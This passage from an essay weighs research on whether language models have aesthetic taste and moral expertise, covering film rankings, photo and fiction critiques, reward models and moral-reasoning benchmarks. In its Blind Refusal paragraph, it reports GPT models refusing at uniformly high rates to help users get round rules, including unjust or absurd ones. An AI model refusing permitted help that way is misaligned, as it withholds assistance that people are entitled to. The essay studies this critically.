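*Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and Satyajit Ray's *Pather Panchali* came near the top, and *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* near the bottom.

Exposure alone can't explain this. The median hit had about 312,000 votes on the film site IMDb, and the median film that only critics admired had about 26,000, so models that favoured the films they had read most about would have chosen the hits. The best single predictor of a film's rank was its average rating from IMDb users, who are mostly not critics. When Jee and Shaw controlled for a film's era, number of votes and user rating, the hits' disadvantage against the 40 films on both lists shrank from 1.19 standard deviations to 0.15. The films that only critics admired came out 0.55 above those 40, and so about 0.70 above the hits. The models therefore favour critics' choices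 more than users' ratings would predict, though much of their ranking agrees with ordinary viewers who rate films. Those viewers are an unusual group too, since someone who votes on a Bengali film from 1955 is probably a film lover.

It is less clear why larger models agree with critics more. They may have more information about obscure films. That would fit the results for OpenAI and Mistral, whose larger models chose obscure acclaimed films over hits more often than their smaller models did, but chose famous acclaimed films over hits about equally often. For Anthropic and Alibaba, both rates rose with model size, and Jee and Shaw can't say what else changed.

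The models were consistent by the standards of wine judges. The rankings from five separate runs correlated at between 0.83 and 0.93, and changing "prefer" to "like more" or "closer to your taste" made little difference. But consistency was easy to achieve here, because the models had only each film's title and date. Someone who had read every review and never seen a film could have produced the same ranking. Jee and Shaw take no position on whether models have taste, and they propose repeating the experiment with plot summaries in place of titles. Until someone does, the result is better evidence about what models have learned from film criticism than about how they would judge a film.

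### Two critiques of one photograph

Models that accept images can at least look at what they are judging. For *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues collected 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism, along with the three highest-ranked replies to each. Nine models then wrote critiques of the same photographs. Four AI judges compared critiques for 100 of the photographs and six of the models. In each comparison, they saw the photograph and two unlabelled critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and picked the one they judged more useful to the photographer.

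The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the model's critique, for four of the six models.

| Critique written by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (small) | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B (small) | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

Over all 600 pairs, the share ranged from 51.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 88.7% for GPT-4o. These two judges agreed on 52.4% of pairs, but given their shares, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance. Their kappa, the measure Hodgson used for wine judges, is therefore only about 0.03. Gemini and Claude agreed on 85.8% of pairs, for a kappa of roughly 0.7.

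The researchers also asked the four judges to rate how similar the two critiques were in substance, from 1 to 5, and the judges largely agreed. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86, and any two judges were within a point of each other on 98% of pairs of critiques. Most pairs scored around 2, or "mostly different". Ghiasvand and colleagues describe the judges' disagreement as "one of preference, not of perception".

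This looks like the split between description and verdict in wine. Robinson and Parker both noticed that the 2003 Pavie was very ripe, but disagreed about whether that made it bad. The AI judges could likewise agree about what two critiques said and disagree about which was better, perhaps because they value thoroughness differently. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, while every model mentioned it in more than 97%, and the models wrote at least twice as much. When the researchers asked for critiques of 30 to 60 words, all four judges chose the model less often. GPT-4o may also favour critiques that resemble its own, since developers train many small models on its output.

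The likeness to wine is only partial, because the judges agreed about the critiques rather than the photographs. A taster who detects leather has noticed something in the wine, but an AI judge could rate two critiques as different without looking at the photograph. Ghiasvand and colleagues measured how closely GPT-5.5's critiques matched the human ones in topic, and the score was 0.65 with the right photograph, 0.58 with no photograph and 0.54 with the wrong one. GPT-5.5 could therefore write a critique on much the same topics from the photographer's title and description alone. GPT-5.5 and another large model, Kimi-K2.6, still relied on the picture more than the small models did, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

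Agreement among the AI judges is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their opinions separately, because the models learned from much the same text, like wine judges who took the same course. Two human annotators rated 150 of the pairs for similarity, and their ratings correlated at only 0.43, half the figure for the AI judges. The models may agree more because of their shared training text, or because they read more carefully.

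### Stories, writers and ordinary readers

A language model can read a whole work of fiction, so judging fiction avoids the problem of looking. Trained writers and ordinary readers often disagree about fiction, which raises the question of which people a model should agree with. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 people with or studying for a master's degree in creative writing and 131 lay readers compared passages by people with passages by AI, all in the style of well-known authors. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, and the lay readers preferred it 44.0% of the time. Lay readers tended to prefer writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Langford would say that this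 reader failed to judge the passage as an example of its kind.

After the models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on high-quality books, the writers preferred the AI passages 62.2% of the time and the lay readers 68.9%. The writers' earlier judgment evidently did not come from a fixed prejudice against AI prose.

Trained writers agree with each other about quality more than general readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.41 for the writers' verdicts and 0.08 for those of college-educated general readers. This fits Hume's view that the shared verdict of good critics sets the standard of taste, but writers who attended similar workshops may have learned the same preferences there.

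*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares an AI judge's scores for passages with the preferences of experts and a crowd of ordinary readers. Both groups tended to prefer passages the judge scored higher for novelty. If one passage scored a point higher than another, the odds that an expert preferred it were about 1.9 times as high. The judge's scores for pragmaticality, roughly how well an expression suits its context, were associated only with the crowd's preferences. One explanation is that the AI judge, like the lay reader of the Wallace imitation, marks down odd phrasing that an expert would recognize as deliberate.

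That judge scored each quality separately. Models do worse when they have to choose the better of two pieces. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested fourteen models, which matched human preferences only 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. The preferences came from 11 professional evaluators, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the material. They scored each piece for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training with a written list of scoring criteria. The pieces in a pair were equal in length and free of factual errors, so the models couldn't rely on those cues.

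AI judges can also be far more certain than the evidence warrants. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by ordinary models with stories by models that reason at length before answering. An AI judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Seven human readers chose it in 55.2% of their votes, and their agreement with each other was barely above chance. One reader picked the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%. Either the AI judge noticed something all the readers missed, or it was responding to some feature of the prose that they don't care about.

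The second explanation seems more likely, given the results of *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). People and an AI judge rated 100 stories by people and 100 by AI on 11 qualities, without being told who wrote which. The human raters found little difference between the two groups. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them full marks for creativity. By the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, it showed no expertise about those stories, like a wine judge who gives every wine 88 points. It did give different scores to the stories by people, but its rankings had little in common with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise).

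The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that AI judges agree closely with people about which story-writing systems are better, but only moderately or weakly about individual stories. Averaging over many stories probably helps when comparing systems, as averaging over tasters does for a wine panel.

### Can training manufacture Hume's joint verdict?

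Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, calls this "industrializing Hume's standard", because it combines thousands of raters' judgments into one verdict that a machine can apply to new cases.

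The comparison has some merit. Combining many opinions cancels out individual quirks, and nobody has to write down the rules of art, which Hume admitted have exceptions. Reward models have also had some success with expert opinion. The best one in *Beyond Correctness* matched the human preferences on English pieces 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best general-purpose model.

But Hume wanted the joint verdict of people with the five traits. Karim only presumes that the raters are experts, and often they aren't. *LitBench* (2025) presents AI judges of creative writing trained on Reddit votes, and acknowledges that it assumes these votes carry information about people's preferences. That may well be true, but nobody checks whether a voter has practice or reads a story twice.

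The choice of raters can reverse the verdict. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 82.7% of trained writers and 44.0% of lay readers preferred the human passage. If developers pooled votes like these, with a share *x* coming from trained writers, the human passage would get 0.44 + 0.387*x* of the total, which exceeds one half only if *x* is more than about 0.16. With one trained writer for every nine lay readers, the reward model would learn to score the AI passage higher. The statistics would be correct, but lay readers would have outvoted the trained writers, the kind of judges Hume wanted to ask.

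Karim's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. He had 117 American users of AI rate answers from four models for clarity, tone, conciseness, originality and quality of prose. A single underlying factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation, and clarity and prose quality contributed to it almost equally. Karim thinks that users merge beauty with usefulness. If so, they lack part of what Hume meant by delicacy. But the answers were an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and advice about a holiday, and few critics would find much beauty in them.

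Raters may also report what they like when developers want to know what is good. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of readers' preferences favoured a story by AI over one by a person. When readers found the AI story the kitschier of the two, those who thought of kitsch as bad art usually enjoyed it less, while those who thought of kitsch as a niche taste enjoyed it slightly more. A vote for the AI story from the second group therefore doesn't show that they thought it well written.

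Converting a panel's verdict to scores would lose information even if the panel were perfect. Hume left Ovid and Horace unranked, but a reward model has to give one of them the higher score. If 60% of raters prefer Ovid, the Bradley–Terry formula gives him a slightly higher score, and a language model trained to maximize the score will learn to write like Ovid every time. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that such differences between readers are systematic, because lay readers and writing students give weight to different features of a text across several collections of stories. It calls a universal standard of good writing a possible oversimplification. Windsor's separate worlds of taste would each need their own reward model.

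It also isn't clear that training on ratings changes a model's verdicts as much as its writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares small models before and after such training, both as writers and as judges of other models' stories. The training made their own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories as judges. Predictability is only one quality of a story, but this result suggests that a model's opinions about stories may come mostly from the text it was first trained on, which includes both critics' reviews and complaints from less informed readers.

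### Is predicting taste the same as having it?

Suppose the training worked, and a model could predict what true judges would say about any new novel. In one sense it would clearly have taste. If we consult critics to find rewarding works, as Levinson held, a reader looking for a good novel would lose nothing by consulting the model instead. The model would also have some of Hume's traits to a degree no person could match. It would have been trained on far more books than anyone can read in a lifetime, and it would hold no personal grudge against an author, although it might reproduce other people's grudges from its training text. And if it applied "graceful" to unfamiliar vases as perceptive people do, it would be doing something Sibley thought requires taste.

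The opposite answer is that the model would know only about critics. Which works critics admire is an ordinary social fact, and on Goldman's definition someone can be an expert on it without having any view about art. A bookmaker might predict a literary prize from the judges' past votes without reading the novels. Hume's critic also takes pleasure in what is good, but the ability to predict critics is no evidence that a model enjoys a poem. Its praise would be like that of someone who calls a film superb after only reading the reviews.

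The two answers differ when critics are wrong. A model that predicted the critics of 1937 perfectly would have praised van Meegeren's fake Vermeer, and one that predicted the critics of 1757 would have ranked Addison far above Bunyan. A person with taste might have disagreed. Someone could test a model for such taste by training it only on text from before, say, 1990, and giving it whole novels that reviewers of the time had ignored or overpraised. If its disagreements with those reviewers tended to match the books' later reputations, it would be doing more than repeating the critics it had read. This test would share a weakness with Hume's test of time, since later opinion may also be fashion.

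When Jee and Shaw asked a model which film it would recommend to a general audience, the new ranking correlated with its "preferred" ranking at only about 0.3. This doesn't prove that the model lacks taste, since a good sommelier can also recommend a wine that she would never drink. But the sommelier also chooses wine to drink herself, whereas the only sign that the critics' ranking is the model's own is that the question contained the word "prefer".

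Fluent criticism is even weaker evidence of expertise. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave a system based on GPT-4o a philosopher's theory of criticism and summaries of 15 critical approaches, from feminist to Marxist. It wrote critiques of little-known artworks, and readers often couldn't tell these from critiques by experts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had GPT-4o rearrange the experts' critiques into three paragraphs and remove anything a viewer couldn't infer from the picture. This probably removed many signs of expertise, and even without these edits, the comparison would have tested only whether the system sounds like a critic.

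Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that AI output is hard to judge fairly because we read it with habits learned from museums and art criticism, where we look for a human mind behind the work. This leads to an "aestheticized Turing test", in which people look for signs of their own ideal of humanness instead of asking whether a person could have written the text. One of their examples is the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who read a chatbot's account, written as if by him, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it vapid, and he could also say what it got wrong because he knew his own reasons. Most critics of AI prose can't check their judgments this way. Hullman and colleagues warn that if we assume AI output lacks some essential quality that nobody can define, studying it becomes pointless because nothing in it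 could change our minds.

That is a fair objection to people who deny that a machine could ever have taste. But Hullman and colleagues also question whether an AI that is right where we can check will be right where we can't. We can often expect this of people, because we know roughly which human abilities go together. A critic who has judged a hundred films well will probably cope with the next one. Nobody has shown that a model's abilities go together in the same way, and small changes in a prompt can alter its answers. A model that agrees with critics about a thousand famous films may therefore be little help with a film nobody has reviewed, which is where we would most want its advice.

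## Language models as moral reasoners

Much of the evidence about how well language models judge moral questions comes from a group led by the philosopher Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part of it that concerns moral reasons. He separates knowing which reasons support an action (analytical competence) from being disposed to act on them (practical competence), since someone can have either without the other. His group has mostly tested analytical competence, so its results are better evidence of whether a model could be a good adviser than of how it would behave when acting on its own.

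*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models don't have moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That may not matter much in an adviser, who only has to judge well. Haas and colleagues raised a more serious doubt in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes their worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Similarly, someone who had memorised a thousand tasting notes could seem to be a wine expert until they were given a wine that the notes didn't cover.

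### Noticing what matters

Researchers usually test models on short written cases. The writer of a case has already left out what doesn't matter, so the model never has to pick the morally relevant facts out of many others. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to test this skill in *Discerning What Matters*. According to Lazar, who took part, they gave 12 cases to models and people in the spring of 2025. Both had to list the relevant features, connect them to reasons and argue for a conclusion, and human judges compared the answers without knowing who wrote them. The models generally beat non-experts on the ordinary cases. When the researchers buried the same kind of case in irrelevant detail, the models did worse relative to the people.

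Twelve cases are very few, and human judges are expensive. The group's next study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4 and no human judges. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They then did so again with distractions added: an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or someone else's unrelated chat. A model that picks out what matters should produce much the same list with and without the distractions.

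To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each phrase into a string of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match. As a baseline, lists for completely unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the plain and distracting versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several of the distractions, so the measure can detect failure.

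This is good evidence of discrimination, and it doesn't require an answer key. But a model could overlook the same important fact in both versions and still get a high score, just as a judge who scores wine by its colour can be perfectly consistent. The measure could also miss a serious error. Suppose ten listed features each match at 0.9, and the distraction makes the model drop the one that decides the case. If that feature's best match falls to 0.6, the average falls only to 0.87. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes might be moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

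Noticing the same facts does not guarantee reaching the same verdict. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, who had used them to test verdicts. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the stories could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two studies differ in more than one way, so they may not conflict. A distracted model may notice the same facts as before but judge them differently. That would resemble the wine judges, who are better at describing a wine than at giving it the same medal twice.

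Lazar's group has also tested whether models can tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that doesn't. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar had users ask for help getting around rules, some of them unjust, absurd or illegitimate and others that there was good reason to uphold. According to Lazar, the GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule. Grok was equally undiscriminating in the other direction, helping with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini did better. Models that treat every rule alike would score badly on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio. Lazar blames the way developers train models to comply with rules, and thinks the models are capable of more.

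### Why the same models look weak and expert

Philosophers did best at giving reasons, and they also wrote the most ambitious test of whether models can give them. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 rubric criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappetising meal to show affection, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

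Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important to a good answer) to −3 (critically harmful). An answer scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. For example, if a rubric has four criteria weighted 3, 2, 1 and −3, an answer that meets the first and third, misses the second and avoids the harmful one earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of 9 possible points, for a score of 78. A language model, GPT-oss-120B, judges which criteria an answer meets. Two human experts who made these judgments independently agreed with a kappa of 0.75, so the criteria are clear enough for people to apply fairly consistently.

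The rubrics don't reward a particular conclusion. Two groups of experts wrote good analyses of 30 of the cases, arguing for opposite conclusions, and their average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 did not differ significantly. A high score therefore means that an answer considers the right things and weighs them openly, whether or not its final recommendation is the better one.

The best models scored between about 60 and 75 out of 100, which the benchmark's creators took as a sign that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were deficient in moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar replied that nobody knows what a score of 70 means, because no person had done the same task under the same conditions. The models had written answers, while the philosophers had written rubrics, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubric it contained.

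| Model | Score for its answer | Score for its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The gap comes partly from the difference between the tasks. Someone who advises a friend about an awkward dinner mentions the two or three things that matter most, whereas a checklist is supposed to include everything. A writer who leaves a point out of an answer may still know about it.

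The other cause is the wording of the philosophers' criteria. The philosophers were told to include only what most good answers would contain, but many criteria required more. Some combined several demands or called for a particular emphasis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the 11,450 published criteria to make them more general. When Zhu and Lazar marked the original answers again with the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

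Both explanations are fair, but neither shows that the models are experts. Any exam gets easier when its questions become less specific, and here models did the rewriting. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. They may be right, but a test on which a model with 3 billion parameters scores within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6 is a poor measure of who is good at ethics.

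The models' rubrics also contained many points that the philosophers' rubrics lacked. On 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 such points across 11 models, against 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, or distinguishing facts from assumptions. This is sound advice that you could give about any dilemma without reading the case. Philosophers more often mentioned what a choice would do to someone's career or to an institution. But the models' additions weren't all generic. They mentioned deception far more often than the philosophers did (185 times against 23), and also respect for someone's dignity (50 against 4).

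Neither scoring method tests whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge. The results support the claim that large models, and perhaps small ones, can identify most of the considerations a philosopher would raise. How well they weigh these considerations is harder to test, yet a person who asks for advice usually already knows that loyalty and honesty both matter and wants to know which should take priority.

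### Ladders of seven statements

Lazar distinguishes local competence, which is reasoning well about one case, from global competence, which concerns how judgments about many cases fit together. Global competence includes consistency (giving the same answer to the same question), robustness (giving the same answer when something irrelevant changes) and coherence (making judgments that make sense together even when the cases differ in relevant ways). He thinks models most need to improve their coherence.

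Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models are more coherent. They asked models to choose between pairs of statements and found a scale of values that fitted the choices. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar suspected that such a scale was too easy to find, and tested whether the preferences carry over to new statements. For example, someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

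They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder of seven statements of increasing strength, with the original in the middle, three weaker versions below it and three stronger ones above. An invented ladder about free speech might run from "people may criticise the government only at home" up to "people may criticise the government anywhere without fear". After people revised some of the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs were in a clear order, 100 of the 146 remained.

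Each model then compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, with the order of the two statements reversed half of the time. A rung's win rate is the share of those 20 comparisons it wins. Against any one comparison statement, the win rate should never fall from one rung to the next one up. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a model with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90, which fails because the fifth rung wins less often than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison statements, each model has 3,000 sequences of win rates, and its score is the share in which the win rate never falls. The table gives the share in which it falls at least once.

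| Model | With reversals, no reasoning before answering | With reversals, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 19.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 20.5% | 29.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.7% | 41.8% |

Letting the GPT models reason before answering helped them a good deal, though it made GLM-4.5 worse. Size did not help reliably, since GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer reversals than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. The models understood the ladders themselves. When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time on average. Their reversals were like those of a wine judge who says one Burgundy is better than another, then ranks a Rioja above the better one and below the worse one.

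The test is strict, because one different choice out of 20 can create a reversal. Even so, the sequences mostly kept to a steady direction, since the closest sequence with no reversals accounted for about 93% of the variation on average. The test is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, but Ajayi and colleagues also describe its win rates as notably flat from rung to rung. Some of its flat sequences may be correct, since a comparison statement can be so much better or worse than a whole ladder that the rung makes no difference. In other cases, the model may not have responded to what changed. The lowest score, 10.1% without a reversal, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from the probabilities of its answers instead of repeated choices. Such probabilities rarely tie, so tiny dips would count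 as reversals, and this probably exaggerates how much later training improved the model.

Reversals were most common on the subjects where people disagree most. Among the models that reasoned first, 89% of sequences about life and species had no reversal, compared with 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing contradictions in the text they learned from. Lazar suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that the character developers train a model to play has coherent values only on subjects close to its training. On other subjects, the model would fall back on the jumble of views it learned from the internet. Whichever explanation is right, the models are least coherent on contested subjects, where people would most want an expert.

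Hodgson's judges did not reliably repeat their own verdicts, but the models tested by Ajayi and colleagues mostly did. A model usually chose the same statement in nearly all of its 20 trials. Much of this consistency is automatic, because the study used a setting that makes a model pick its most probable answer each time. Swapping the order of the statements was a better test of consistency, and most choices stayed the same. Wording can matter more than order. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show some biases in moral decisions more strongly than people do, and that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

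Moral philosophers' verdicts also change with the order and wording of the cases, so unstable verdicts don't make a model a worse candidate for moral expertise than the human candidates. Lazar expects the objection that he holds machines to a standard few people meet. He answers that courts, professional rules and other people's disapproval keep incoherent humans' behavior roughly acceptable, and that an AI system may have nothing equivalent.

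### Advice that impresses readers

The most widely reported result about AI and moral expertise comes from *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

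As the title indicates, this is perceived expertise, and there are several reasons to give it little weight. The readers were not experts, so they faced Cholbi's problem of recognising good moral advice without already knowing the answer. Readers also respond to things other than the quality of the advice. Lazar has become sceptical of human preferences partly because length and style often sway raters, and his own group's first study relied on such preferences.

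Language models also have an advantage over columnists because developers train them on the choices of human raters, which gives them a great deal of practice at writing what people like to read. We should expect them to impress readers whether or not their moral judgment is good.

Agreement with people's own moral judgments is a better sign, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's moral judgments correlated highly with people's but agreed with them only weakly on other measures. High correlation doesn't guarantee agreement, since a model that rated every action exactly two points more harshly than people do would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same rating.

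Even close agreement with the public would not make a model a moral expert, because an expert should sometimes disagree with most people. Agreement with thoughtful people from different traditions, on cases new to both them and the model, would be stronger evidence of expertise. MoReBench drew on philosophers from ten countries, but more than half were from the United States, and they agreed on what to consider rather than on what to do.

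### Reasonable instead of correct

None of these tests uses an answer key. Lazar avoids one on principle, because he does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. He follows John Rawls, who thought that citizens of a liberal democracy will always disagree about deep moral questions. Lazar's group therefore asks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. When the group tested models on first-person video clips, it rejected an earlier benchmark's multiple-choice questions because they presuppose right answers, and many of the clips turned out to be ambiguous.

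This approach suits the argument from taste because a researcher can find that one model is more competent than another without taking a side on whether there are moral facts, much as the organizers of a wine competition can test their judges without a theory of what makes wine good.

But deciding where the acceptable range ends is itself a moral judgment. The articulate slave owner who was a problem for Severini's account can meet the demand for good reasoning here too. Only the demand for social acceptability excludes him, and it would not have excluded him in Virginia in 1750. Lazar could reply that the relevant range is what would be acceptable in a society whose members treat each other as free and equal. That standard excludes slavery, but it is a moral ideal, and Rawls himself regarded the idea of the reasonable as a moral one.

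I don't think this invalidates the tests. Anyone who designs a test has to assume something, and the view that slavery is wrong is a far safer assumption than any verdict on a trolley case. But it does mean that a score for reasonableness isn't neutral between moral outlooks. A realist can also say that the standard works only because it gets some moral facts right, in which case it doesn't support the idea that moral expertise is possible without moral facts.

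The standard is also too lenient to identify experts. If two well-informed and decent advisers disagreed about whether a woman should stop her father's treatment, both would pass, because both answers are reasonable. Lazar's word "competence" seems right, because his tests can show that a model isn't a bad judge, but not that it is better than most people, as an expert has to be. Hume's standard had a similar limit, since it left Ovid and Horace unranked.

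Lazar worries about this generosity for a different reason. Some views are reasonable but unpleasant, such as a libertarian morality based entirely on selfish non-interference. We tolerate such views in our neighbours, but Lazar doubts that we should accept them in an AI system far more powerful than any person. One alternative is a system that follows a demanding conception of moral truth. Lazar calls this a "loving machine god" and thinks it should terrify anyone who doesn't share that conception. He prefers to treat a powerful AI system like a state and require it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it cannot reasonably reject, though someone would still have to decide which rejections are reasonable.

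### One mechanism for many standards

Researchers can also look inside a model while it judges, which they can't easily do with a wine judge. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether a model judges a theft with the same parts it uses to judge bad manners or a clumsy piece of work. The study covers 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

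The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs contrasted by a moral standard, and others by a standard of prudence, manners, evidence or aesthetics. In one aesthetic pair, someone either trims or hacks the hedges in front of a historic mansion. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study confirmed which standard each pair involved. The researchers then gave each model a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is" to complete, and measured how strongly it favoured words like "right" and "good" over words like "wrong" and "bad".

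A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To measure how much a head contributes to a verdict, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. In each model they chose ten heads that seemed to matter especially for moral verdicts and tested them on new pairs. Specifically moral heads should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on other pairs. These ten accounted for the same share on both when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and a slightly smaller share on moral pairs when it didn't (0.90).

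Removing the ten heads weakened moral and non-moral verdicts about equally, by roughly a fifth to a quarter. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from an older benchmark, removing them reduced the gap between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by more than a third, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

The models can still identify which standard is at issue. When the researchers asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models agreed with the human annotators between 81% and 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information has a small influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models where the researchers could test this, interfering with the information that marks a phrase as moral weakened the moral verdicts by a few per cent and the other verdicts by less.

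Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters and also found moral distinctions inside them, with separate internal patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed the models' answers in predictable ways. The two results are compatible, because a model could represent different kinds of wrong separately and still use the same components to reach a verdict on each.

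I think this is weak support for step 4 of the argument from taste, which says that moral verdicts are like verdicts of taste in whatever makes expertise possible. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads played just as large a part in judging whether it is good to win a raffle, which involves neither conduct nor taste. They seem to carry a general signal of good or bad, and using the same signal for moral and aesthetic judgments doesn't make a model that is expert in one expert in the other. The aesthetic pairs were also easy. You don't need taste to know that hacking at a hedge is worse than trimming it, so the experiment can't show whether a model that judges difficult paintings well would judge difficult dilemmas well.

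The researchers took the average internal difference between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs and added it to the models' processing of the moral pairs. The moral verdicts became more favourable in all 14 models, which suggests that a model's different kinds of verdict may be hard to change separately.

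## Training AI judges where answers cannot be checked

Lazar's tests don't determine which of two reasonable answers is better, and somebody has to know that to train a model to give the better one. Developers can check answers in programming and mathematics by running the program or verifying the proof, but they have no such check in ethics. Three proposals describe how to produce good AI judges without one. They are still plans, so for now we can only ask whether they should work in principle.

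### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog calls the first plan an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers adjust the AIs until the grades improve. The resulting AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, although they treat a wildly wrong conclusion as a sign of faulty reasoning.

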